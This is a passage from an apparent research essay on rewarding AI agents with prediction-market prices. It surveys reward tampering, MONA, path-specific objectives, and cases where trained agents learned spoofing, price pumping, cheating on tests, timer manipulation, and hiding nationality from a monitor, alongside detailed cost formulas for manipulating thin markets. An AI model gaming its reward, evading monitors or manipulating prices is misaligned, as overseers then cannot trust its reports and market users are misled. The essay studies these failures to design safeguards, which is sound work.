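In the panel case, pushing the price away from approval fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, since the designer uses the price only because it should track approval. Their definition excludes gaming, in which an agent collects unintended reward without interfering with the process that computes it. A designer who simply rewards a high price and allows trading has arguably asked for purchases, so the problem there may be a badly chosen reward. The distinction matters because Everitt and colleagues'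 remedies take away an agent's reason to interfere with a reward process but don't help a designer choose a sound reward.

### Barring trades or using a price the agent can't affect

Barring the agent from trading stops it from moving the price with its own orders, but the market also loses whatever the agent knows about its own plan. The agent can still sway traders or judges, and it might persuade somebody else to trade for it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that protecting the reward process from the agent will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer designs that give the agent no incentive to interfere with that process.

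One such design makes the agent judge future events by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. In a small grid world that illustrates this, an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can have it corrected by visiting the user, and can also rewrite it directly.

| Agent | What it does |
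|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rewrites the function so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current function and allows for how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores how a correction would change its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The equivalent for a price would be to score the agent's plan with a frozen model of how the market prices plans. No purchase could change that score. But the model would miss anything traders learned later, and the agent could still earn reward by exploiting the model's errors.

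Another design pays the agent according to what would have happened if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the panel case, the designer would estimate what the noon price would have been if the agent had submitted its plan and then done nothing, with no orders, no messages to traders and no contact with the judges. The estimate has to include the plan because otherwise the price wouldn't reflect the agent's work. This price is hard to estimate because the market it comes from never took place. The method requires traders to react the same way in the real and imagined cases, and the calculation can take a lot of computation. The agent may also still have a reason to gather information about the imagined case, possibly by unwelcome means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences.

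### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the designer choose which paths from an agent's actions to its reward count. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. An asset's market price is one of their examples, since influencing it on purpose may be illegal. The agent learns to maximise the effect of its actions on reward through every path that avoids the delicate part. The calculation uses an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed anyway.

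In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent values the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

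This works well for the trading-profit half of *U*. An agent that values each trade as if its orders did not affect the price can respond to prices but has no reason to move them. The other half is harder, because the agent can increase its reward for the noon price only by affecting that price. If the designer marks the price as delicate, the agent also loses its incentive to do better work. The designer would instead have to mark the agent's orders, its messages and its dealings with the judges as delicate, while still counting the plan's effect on the price. Even then, the plan is itself a message to traders, so a plan that hides its own weaknesses would raise the price along the permitted path.

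Experiments also can't measure these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, so the designer needs a good simulation or an approximation. An agent with no reason to influence something can still influence it by accident. In a simulated news service, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random.

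### Short horizons and approval

Another remedy trains the agent to look only one step ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later, so it can teach an agent to set up a trick now and collect on it afterwards. Under MONA, training credits the action only with

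$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove. The overseer supplies the foresight that training no longer does. The researchers mention prediction markets as one possible source of approval, as long as the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the agent acts.

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its code passed them but did badly on proper tests that the model hadn't written. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on the proper tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

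In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It didn't learn to do this under MONA, but the hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model then made. A market price could have the same flaw if traders set it after seeing the consequences of the agent's action.

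Short-horizon training also doesn't discourage manipulation that pays off within a single step. In the earlier example, the agent buys 100 contracts, expects to lose $5 on them and gains $10 from the higher noon price. If it buys in one step and the designer reads the price in the next, short-horizon training counts only the $5 loss and so discourages the purchase. If the agent sends its plan and its order together and the designer reads the price straight afterwards, in the same step, training counts a net gain of $5 and so encourages the purchase.

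The accounting can make this worse, because the loss on the contracts doesn't arrive until the panel gives its verdict six months later. If the designer values the contracts at the noon price until then, 100 contracts bought at an average of 0.65 and now priced at 0.70 show a profit of $5. The purchase then earns $15 within the step, and a short-sighted agent ignores the later loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent single-step tricks and that the agent can still gain by misleading whoever gives the approval. The method also lowers performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. They cite move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For the AI systems of early 2025, they recommended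 closer monitoring instead of this method.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An agent may never discover that moving the price increases its reward, so *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the agent would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the agent does it.

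Their main test for reinforcement learning was a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. They trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so the agents should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards, even though each learner was trained only on its current reward.

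Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, without the selection used in population-based training. Those agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that had just cooperated was likely to do so again, so Q-learning credited the current move with some of the earlier move's benefit.

The same could happen with prices. Suppose a company trains twenty short-sighted agents, each in its own market, and keeps copying the ones with the highest rewards. It may end up with an agent that buys a little every day to build up the price, even though no single day's training encouraged this. Krueger and colleagues largely fixed the problem in their small tests by rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next, but the fix did not work well in their simulated news service.

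*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a forecasting model could come to influence what it forecasts without anyone training it to. One is selection of this kind. The model might also search for the output with the highest expected score, be developed by a process that doesn't rely on gradient updates (the small adjustments of ordinary training), or generalise poorly, as when a model trained on historical prices is moved to a live market.

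### Trading agents in simulated markets

Several experiments have put trained agents in simulated markets where manipulation was profitable. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained an agent to maximise its profit from trading a stock. Without prompting, the agent discovered spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Byrd then used a program that recognises spoofing to reshape the reward. The agent stopped spoofing and stayed profitable, though it earned less than it would have by spoofing.

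*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) trained an agent over 500 rounds of 21 steps each. Small purchases moved the simulated price disproportionately, so an agent could profit by pushing the price up gradually and then selling. The trained agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. Over 1,000 new rounds, its average profit was clearly above zero when random price movements were small or moderate. When those movements were large, the profit was too small to distinguish from chance.

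The agent did settle on a manipulative pattern, but part of that pattern came from the formula for its training reward, not from a search for profit. The formula gave the agent credit for the value of what it bought, although buying costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold first instead.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a similar cycle in a network with only 162 parameters. The researchers trained it for 200 generations with an evolutionary method, the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues warned about. The network learned to build up a holding, push the price up and sell, for an average return of 50% over 20 test runs. So even a small network can find this sort of strategy, at least in a simple market that allows it.

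All of these agents earned only trading profit, the second term of *U*, so manipulation benefited them only if it made money in the market. In the panel case, an agent could benefit from manipulation even if its trades lost money.

### Language models that game their rewards

The evidence on language models comes mostly from programming, where a model earns reward for passing tests. *MONA*'s experiments show training producing unwanted behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, reports that on a tool-use benchmark DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the task in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the extra training increased the behaviour, though the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

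The survey also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some leading models exploited visible tests or stored answers, and some manipulated the timer that measured their performance. Manipulating a timer is similar to pushing a price just before the designer reads it, since both change the measurement without changing the work.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests whether giving a model good values first would prevent this. The researchers put OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through character training, which aims to instil rules or values, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where it could cheat. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special code for the tests. Character training did not prevent the cheating. A model that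 starts out well behaved may therefore still learn to move the price if it is later trained on a price reward.

The designer can also overlook an opportunity. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates programming tasks made from real software projects. Task builders usually copy a project's full history and reset the files to a date before someone fixed a bug. The fix may still be in the copied history, where an agent can look it up instead of solving the problem.

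None of these language models had a market to trade in. The experiments show that models learn to exploit flaws in tests, monitors and stored data when training rewards it, and a price the agent can move is a similar kind of flaw. These studies did not test how often a language model would discover it, or at what value of *w*.

### Whether the agent has to want the reward

In Turner's view, reward shapes an agent's behaviour but need not become its goal, so *U* describes only what training strengthens. If the agent never buys contracts during training, training can't strengthen that behaviour, however large *w* is.

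An accident in the *MONA* experiments supports this. In one run of the loan task, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality openly. The researchers think this is because it already tended to avoid the subject before training, so the reward had few open mentions to reinforce.

An agent can learn to move prices without wanting anything, because training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* points out. A few early purchases are enough, and a capable model may well make them, because it can read how its reward works and think of buying contracts on its first attempt. Hudson's example goes further, with a model that searches for the output with the highest score and so would choose its actions for their effect on the score.

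The two views lead to different predictions once training is over. Suppose the designer tells the agent that today's price won't count towards its reward, and the agent believes this. An agent that buys contracts to get reward should then stop buying, but one that has merely learned to buy before noon may carry on.

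## What it costs to move a price, and why thin markets are cheap to move

The earlier examples assumed that each contract the agent buys raises the price by a fixed amount, λ. In a market that runs on Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, λ depends on the current price and on one number the market's designer chooses, so the cost of moving the price has an exact formula.

### The cost of a push under the logarithmic rule

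The market's designer chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter, which is measured in dollars. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the payment for changing a price as *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, for the outcome that occurs. A trader who raises the price of approval from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore gains $b\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the panel approves and loses $b\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$ if it rejects.

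To the trader this looks like an ordinary purchase. The trader pays

$$\text{cost} = b\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

and receives

$$x = b\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}$$

contracts, each worth $1 if the panel approves. The payment covers the most the trader can lose, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give as a reason to run such a market through contracts and not through scores.

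Let *b* be $100. Moving the price from 0.60 to 0.80 takes $69.31, which buys 98 contracts. If the panel approves, the trader makes $28.77, and if it rejects, the trader loses the whole $69.31. When 0.60 is the true chance of approval, the average loss is $10.46. In general, if $p_0$ is the true probability, the expected loss is

$$b\left[p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}+(1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}\right]$$

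The expression in brackets is the relative entropy of $p_0$ from $p_1$, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The agent must have $69 available to make this push, but it loses only about $10.50 on average.

### The best push for an agent that wants a high price

Suppose the agent agrees with the starting price $p_0$, and a price rise of 1.00 is worth *w* to it. Raising the price a little further adds reward at a rate of *w*, and adds expected loss at a rate of $b(p-p_0)/[p(1-p)]$. The agent stops when the two are equal:

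$$p-p_0=\frac{w}{b}\,p(1-p)$$

With *w* = $50 and *b* = $100, it takes the price from 0.60 to about 0.70. The table shows why it stops there.

| New price | Purchases | Average loss | Extra reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | $2.53 | $0.02 | $0.50 | $0.48 |
| 0.70 | $28.77 | $2.26 | $5.00 | $2.74 |
| 0.80 | $69.31 | $10.46 | $10.00 | −$0.46 |
| 0.90 | $138.63 | $31.12 | $15.00 | −$16.12 |

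Moving the price by the first point costs two cents and earns fifty. For small pushes, the loss grows with the square of the distance while the reward grows in proportion to it, so a push half as large earns half as much but loses only a quarter as much. As with a fixed λ, some push is therefore profitable for any positive *w* unless the designer bars trading or charges a fee. A larger *b* only makes the most profitable push smaller.

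(An agent with its own estimate *q* of the chance of approval follows the same formula with *q* in place of $p_0$, whatever the starting price. Each contract moves the price by about $p(1-p)/b$, so the λ of 0.001 in the earlier examples corresponds to a *b* of about $240 at a price of 0.60.)

These figures assume that nobody trades against the agent before noon, that trading is free and that the agent has the cash. They also assume that the agent cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse agent would push less because of the 40% chance of losing everything it spent. Finally, they assume that the price doesn't affect the panel's verdict. If it did, a push that swayed the verdict would recover part of its cost.

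### Two ways to push for less

The agent may be able to sell its contracts before the verdict. Hanson notes that the logarithmic market maker has no gap between its buying and selling prices, so a trader who buys contracts and then sells them back gets all the money back if nobody else trades in between. An agent that buys at 11:59 and sells at 12:01 would then lose nothing, so it has no reason to stop at 0.70 and will push the price as far as its cash allows. The designer can prevent this by making the agent keep its contracts until the panel rules.

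A trader who buys a contract on an order book and immediately sells it back loses the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket contracts and found that the median gap was about 4% of the price for contracts trading between 0.40 and 0.60. At 0.60, that is 2.4 cents a contract.

Refunds also make it cheaper to push the price. When the panel reviews a random tenth of the plans and the market refunds all trades on the rest, the agent pays for its push only one time in ten, so its expected loss falls by a factor of ten. This has the same effect as cutting *b* from $100 to $10, and the best push now takes the price from 0.60 to 0.93. A possible fix, based on Wang and Pfeiffer's design for decision markets, is for the designer to keep the traders' money in every case and pay $10 instead of $1 on each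 winning contract for a reviewed plan. This restores the agent's expected loss, but it also multiplies the designer's expected subsidy by ten.

### Price impact when people set the prices

No one chooses λ in a market where people set the prices. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, showed how it can arise from the mix of traders. In the simplest version of the model, an insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers see only the total of all orders. The market makers set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. If most orders are random, a large purchase tells them little and they barely move the price. If few are, the same purchase probably came from the insider, and they raise the price a lot. In the notation of Kyle's later summary, *Market Microstructure Invariance* (2023),

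$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_F}{2\sigma_U}$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the standard deviation of what the insider knows and $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of noise trading.

Suppose the insider's knowledge typically shifts the contract's value by 20 cents and noise traders typically buy or sell 100 contracts. Then λ is 0.001. If noise traders buy or sell only 10, λ is 0.01, and an agent with a *w* of $10 will distort the price by the ten points that previously took a *w* of $100. (The model assumes normally distributed values, which a contract paying $1 or nothing can't have, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

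The price in a market on the agent's own plan is easy to move, because few people would trade in it at random and the agent may know far more about the plan than anyone else.

Market makers who knew *w* could mark the price down to offset the push, but often they won't know whether the trader has an outside stake at all. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) found that if other participants are unsure whether the trader has a stake, and the possible stake is large enough, they can no longer trust the trades, and the equilibrium in which trades reveal what the trader knows breaks down.

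Data from Polymarket broadly fit the idea that busier markets are harder to move. Dubach cites a study of the 2024 US presidential election market in which λ fell roughly tenfold as the market matured. In Dubach's own sample, a market with twice the trading volume had about a third more contracts on offer near the current price, after controlling for the market's age, subject and price level. Estimates of λ need care because Polymarket's public data feed doesn't record who started a trade, and guesses based on the feed matched the blockchain record only 59% of the time.

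### The constant-product rule on Manifold

Manifold, a prediction market site that runs mainly on play money, uses a different automated market maker. It holds *y* contracts that pay if the event happens and *n* that pay if it doesn't, and sets the price at $n/(n+y)$. When someone spends money on approval contracts, the program turns the money into equal numbers of both kinds, then hands over just enough approval contracts to return the product *yn* to its old value. Moving the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore costs

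$$\sqrt{yn}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}-\sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right)$$

If the market opened at 0.50 with 100 contracts of each kind, going from 0.60 to 0.80 costs $77.53 and loses about $12 on average. An agent with a *w* of $50 would again stop at about 0.70. So the choice between these two rules matters little at middling prices. The constant-product rule becomes much more expensive near the extremes: a move from 0.95 to 0.99 costs $559, against $161 under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $100. (Manifold's actual rule is a generalisation that lets a market open at prices other than 0.50.)

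The amount of money in a market affects the cost of moving its price far more than the formula does. According to Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022), a market's creator paid a fee of 50 units of play money, which became the subsidy. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi describe a field experiment on manipulation in which they bet only in Manifold markets where a five-point move cost at most 200 units, or about $2 at the time. Their final sample had 817 markets, with an average of 27 traders each. Near a price of 0.50, a cost of $2 for five points corresponds to a *b* of about $19. The sample shows that cheap markets were easy to find, although it doesn't represent Manifold as a whole because they selected markets by cost.

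### Why markets on human judgments tend to be thin

Correcting a price in a small market pays very little. If the agent has pushed the price from 0.60 to 0.70 and *b* is $100, a trader who knows that 0.60 is right can expect to make $2.26 by pushing it back, the same amount the agent expects to lose. At $30 an hour, $2.26 pays for about four and a half minutes of the trader's time to read the plan.

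Late settlement also reduces what the trader gains by pushing the price back. The trader has to tie up $15.42 until the panel rules in six months, which at 4% annual interest costs 31 cents of the $2.26.

Traders also have limited attention, and they concentrate it on a few subjects. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, examined 764,000 Polymarket events and found that the largest 1% accounted for 64% of trading volume. On Kalshi, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports a median of 127 trades per market in politics, the highest of any subject. Even contracts that professionals might want can lack depth. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 673 Polymarket contracts on unlikely events in September 2026 and found that only 159 had $100,000 or more in waiting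 offers. None of these figures come from markets on a panel's verdict. A company that opened a separate market for each of its agent's plans would add many small questions that interest hardly anyone outside it.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains why such markets may not trade at all. Traders have to settle on the same contract, out of a vast number of possible ones, and on the same time to trade, since an offer left open for long is likely to attract someone with newer information. In the extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will then trade with that person, so an unsubsidised market produces no information. The agent may be the only informed trader on the day it submits a plan.

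### What a larger subsidy buys

The subsidy that draws informed traders to an automated market maker also determines how much it costs to manipulate the price, because both depend on *b*. If the starting forecast is the designer's own, Hanson's formula caps the designer's expected cost at *b* times the entropy of that forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. For a market that opens at 0.60, the cap is $67 when *b* is $100.

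To limit an agent with a *w* of $50 to moving the price by one point instead of ten, the designer needs a *b* of about $1,190, at an expected cost of up to $800 per plan. That is a lot to spend on protecting a reward that varies by only $50 as the price goes from 0 to 1. But the required subsidy is proportional to *w*, so the designer can save money by making the agent's reward depend less on the price.

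Part of the $800 pays traders to correct errors in the price. A trader who finds a ten-point error in the larger market can expect to make $27 from correcting it, which pays for nearly an hour of reading. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues on these grounds that *b* should reflect how important the question is. But the agent can collect the subsidy too. If it privately knows that the chance of approval is 0.75, it can expect to earn about $59 by moving the price from 0.60 to 0.75.

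### Averaged prices and random reading times

The best evidence on averaging comes from bets on bitcoin. Polymarket offers a contract that pays if bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found signs that some holders of this contract traded bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds to push its price past its starting level. Like the agent, these traders had a stake in a price they could move by trading, although the price settled a contract and didn't reward any work.

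Until August 2026 the contract settled on a single reading of the price. Polymarket then switched to an average, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 wallets as likely manipulators. Those wallets made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the switch, and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers picked them for their earlier profits. But late pushes also stopped changing who won, and the researchers found no sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the full minute.

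A longer contract helped as well. After the five-minute contract launched, net order flow in bitcoin during the last ten seconds rose by about 50%, compared with about 7% for the fifteen-minute contract.

Averaging worked there because many other people trade bitcoin and a push fades within seconds. If the designer averages the panel contract's price over a day, and other traders undo the agent's push after a sixth of that day, *w* in effect drops from $50 to about $8 and the best push shrinks from ten points to two. If nobody undoes the push, the agent can buy before the averaging starts, and both the price and its average will stay at 0.70 all day. Averaging would still make a quick round trip riskier, since the agent would have to hold its contracts all day while others could sell.

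Reading the price at one secret random moment in the day gives the agent the same expected reward as averaging the price over the day, so it is just as good at discouraging the agent from briefly pushing the price. But a single reading is noisier, which makes it a worse reward to train on.

### Fees

At a price of 0.60, with *w* = $50 and *b* = $100, the first contract the agent buys raises its reward by 12 cents. A fee of 2 cents per contract lowers the most profitable price for the agent to push to only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69. A fee of 12 cents stops the manipulation, but honest traders then have no reason to correct the price until it is more than 12 cents wrong, so the designer would be tolerating larger errors than the ten-point manipulation the fee prevents.

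Actual fees are much lower than this. Manifold's 2022 schedule charged buyers 13% of the bet times the chance of losing it, or about 3 cents on a contract at 0.60. Dai and colleagues report that fees on the five-minute bitcoin contract were highest at even odds, at roughly 1.8%.

A fee that applies only to the agent does better. Polymarket's fee on those bitcoin contracts is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and so is the effect of one contract on a logarithmic market's price. If the designer charges the agent $(w/b)\,p(1-p)$ for each contract it buys, and credits it the same amount for each one it sells, the fee exactly cancels the reward from moving the price. The agent then buys or sells until the price equals its estimate, so the price still reflects its information. The fee works only if the designer can tell which trades are the agent's, and it doesn't cancel the reward the agent gets when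 other traders copy its purchases.

### Position limits

An agent that may hold at most 20 contracts can raise the price from 0.60 to 0.65, and one that may spend at most $10 can raise it to 0.64. Both limits restrict informed trading as well as manipulation, so an agent that correctly puts the chance of approval at 0.75 still has to stop at 0.65 under the contract limit.

A limit on each account is also easy to get around. Pushing the price all the way to 0.70 takes about 46 contracts, so an agent with three accounts could do it despite a 20-contract limit. Dai and colleagues had to treat each of 243,155 wallets as a separate trader, because the blockchain doesn't show when several belong to the same person. A company running its own market could check identities, though the agent might still get others to buy for it.

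## Whether other traders push a manipulated price back

The cost figures so far are for a market where nobody trades against the agent before noon. But once the agent has pushed the price from 0.60 to 0.70, anyone who still thinks 0.60 is right can expect to make money by selling. A trader who profits by pushing a manipulated price back is a counter-trader. If enough counter-traders act before noon, the agent still pays for its push but gets no extra reward.

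### Why manipulators might make prices more accurate

Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* that if almost anyone can trade, a market should become more accurate as more wealthy people want to manipulate it. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) formalized this argument by adding a manipulator to Kyle's model, in which market makers see only the total of all orders. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target, but the other traders are unsure what that target is. These traders adjust for the average target, so it has no effect on the price. The rest of the manipulation is unpredictable and looks to them like random trading.

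Random trading is good for anyone who knows something. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, the insider expects to earn

$$\frac{\sigma_F\,\sigma_U}{2}$$

where $\sigma_F$ is again the standard deviation of what the insider knows and $\sigma_U$ is that of random trading. With values of 20 cents and 100 contracts, the insider expects to make $10. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles the random trading to 200 contracts, the insider expects $20. Kyle's insider responds by trading twice as heavily, which cancels the added noise and leaves the price exactly as accurate as before. Accuracy improves if the extra profit also pays for research. If it costs $15 to study the plan properly, nobody will do it for $10, but somebody might for $20.

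This is a claim about averages. Hanson accepts that a single purchase can move the price if other traders suspect the buyer knows something and don't know how much the buyer wants to manipulate it.

Even if prices are right on average, training can still reward the agent for buying. Suppose the other traders expect it to buy 100 contracts to raise its reward, and each contract moves the price by 0.001. They mark the price down by 0.10 to allow for this, so when the agent buys its 100 contracts, the noon price is 0.60, which is correct. But if the agent buys nothing in one attempt, the traders take the missing order as bad news and the noon price is 0.50. The agent gets more reward when it buys, so training strengthens the buying.

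### How the agent differs from Hanson's manipulator

The model assumes that traders don't mind risk, pay nothing to trade and never run out of money. It also assumes that there is only one manipulator and that everyone knows how strongly it wants to move the price. A designer can help satisfy the last assumption by publishing *w*, but the others may not hold for an AI agent with a large budget or private knowledge.

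The agent can buy again every time other traders push the price back. On a logarithmic market maker with *b* = $100, each push from 0.60 to 0.70 takes $28.77 of the agent's cash, and undoing it takes $15.42 of the counter-traders' cash. Five counter-traders with $50 each can undo 16 pushes, but not a seventeenth. By then the agent has spent about $490 and expects to lose about $38 of it. With a *w* of $50, this is not worth it, because the higher price earns the agent only $5. But if trading losses don't reduce its reward, the agent will keep buying until the counter-traders run out of money.

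Other traders may also correct a manipulated price only partly when they don't know who placed the order. If an anonymous order raises the price from 0.60 to 0.70, they may think it equally likely that the buyer has good evidence for 0.70 and that the buyer only wants a higher price, in which case 0.60 is right. Their best estimate is then 0.65. If the order was manipulation, half of the price increase remains even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

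Even when other traders know the agent is the buyer, they can't be sure it is manipulating the price, because it may know more than they do. Hanson treats manipulators as noise traders, but the agent's orders mix information with manipulation, so selling to it is risky. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider could move a price from 65% to 64% if a manipulator couldn't move it to 66%. If other traders can't tell an insider from a manipulator, they have to respond to both in the same way.

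Data from Kalshi suggest that this problem is worse in narrow markets, and a contract on one agent's plan is about as narrow as a market can be. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades and found that informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones.

### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in an experiment published in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. People traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half learned the second, so together they had enough information to work out the answer. In some markets, the experimenters also paid certain traders according to the median price, which gave them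 a reason to push it up.

The manipulators had nearly the same objective as the agent in the panel case. They failed because the other traders knew which way they wanted the price to go and allowed for it.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to guess the asset's value by watching the market. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. Manipulators earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a target value unrelated to the true one. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

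Deck and colleagues then made manipulation as easy as they could. Eight traders, each with 300 units of experimental money and the same kind of private clues, traded an asset worth either 100 or 0 in 20 rounds of three minutes each. In 16 of the rounds they faced a manipulator who knew the asset's true value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash. Trading profits and losses didn't affect the manipulator's pay. The manipulator earned up to $12.50 a round, and only when forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong value.

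This time the market failed, and the average price in the session with manipulators had a correlation of only 0.02 with the best estimate anyone could make from all eight clues. The correlation was 0.69 in ordinary markets and 0.59 in markets where the traders simply had more cash. Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than guessing because their bets tended to go against the truth.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they played, at the ordinary traders' expense. Hanson argues that informed traders enter the market because they expect to win money from manipulators. But these manipulators knew more than anyone else in the market, so trading against them lost money.

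Deck and colleagues found that the waiting offers still contained useful information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers, and the best forecasters watched the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell. A designer could therefore base part of the reward on waiting offers, but an agent trained on it would have a reason to place misleading offers too.

#### Why the results differ

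Extra cash alone can't explain the failure, because the markets with extra cash and no manipulator still worked. The most likely explanation is how the manipulators were paid. In the two earlier experiments, manipulators lost their own money when they traded at bad prices, and each could leave the costly trades to the others. Deck and colleagues' manipulators worked alone and lost none of their own money. But they also had more money to trade with and better information, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the failure. It used only one group of traders for each condition, so the result could also be due to chance.

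In the panel case, much depends on whether the designer makes the agent bear its trading losses. If so, the agent resembles the manipulators of 2006. An agent trained only on the noon price, with a budget to spend, is closer to Deck and colleagues' manipulators. It is at a disadvantage to them, though, because everyone knows it is rewarded for a high price, while their manipulators wanted a high price in some rounds and a low one in others.

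The effect of manipulation on the reward can also depend on when the price is read. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz in which a robot bought early and sold late, whatever the price. When the asset's value was low and some people knew it, the robot raised the average price but had no significant effect on the last price. In that market, the robot would have distorted the reward more if it were based on the average price than if it were based on the last.

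*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) studied managers who made decisions using market prices. The managers made too little use of the information in the prices when the market had manipulators. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating. A training program can't make this mistake because it uses whatever price it is given, but its designer can make it by lowering *w* when the price looks suspicious, which also weakens the reward for good work.

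Rasooly and Rozzi cite eight laboratory studies of manipulation, including a 2017 study by Patrick Buckley and Fergal O'Brien, and warn against relying on them too heavily. The traders are typically undergraduates reasoning about abstract questions, such as how many balls are in an urn, and in most studies the researchers can afford to run only a handful of markets.

### Election markets and racetracks

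Earlier evidence from real markets suggested that other traders do push manipulated prices back. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied about a century of attempts to manipulate US political betting markets. They conclude, in a passage quoted by Deck and colleagues, that nearly every attack moved prices at first but that the changes "were quickly reversed". They also placed 15 bets of their own on two related markets about the 2000 presidential election. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, and their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

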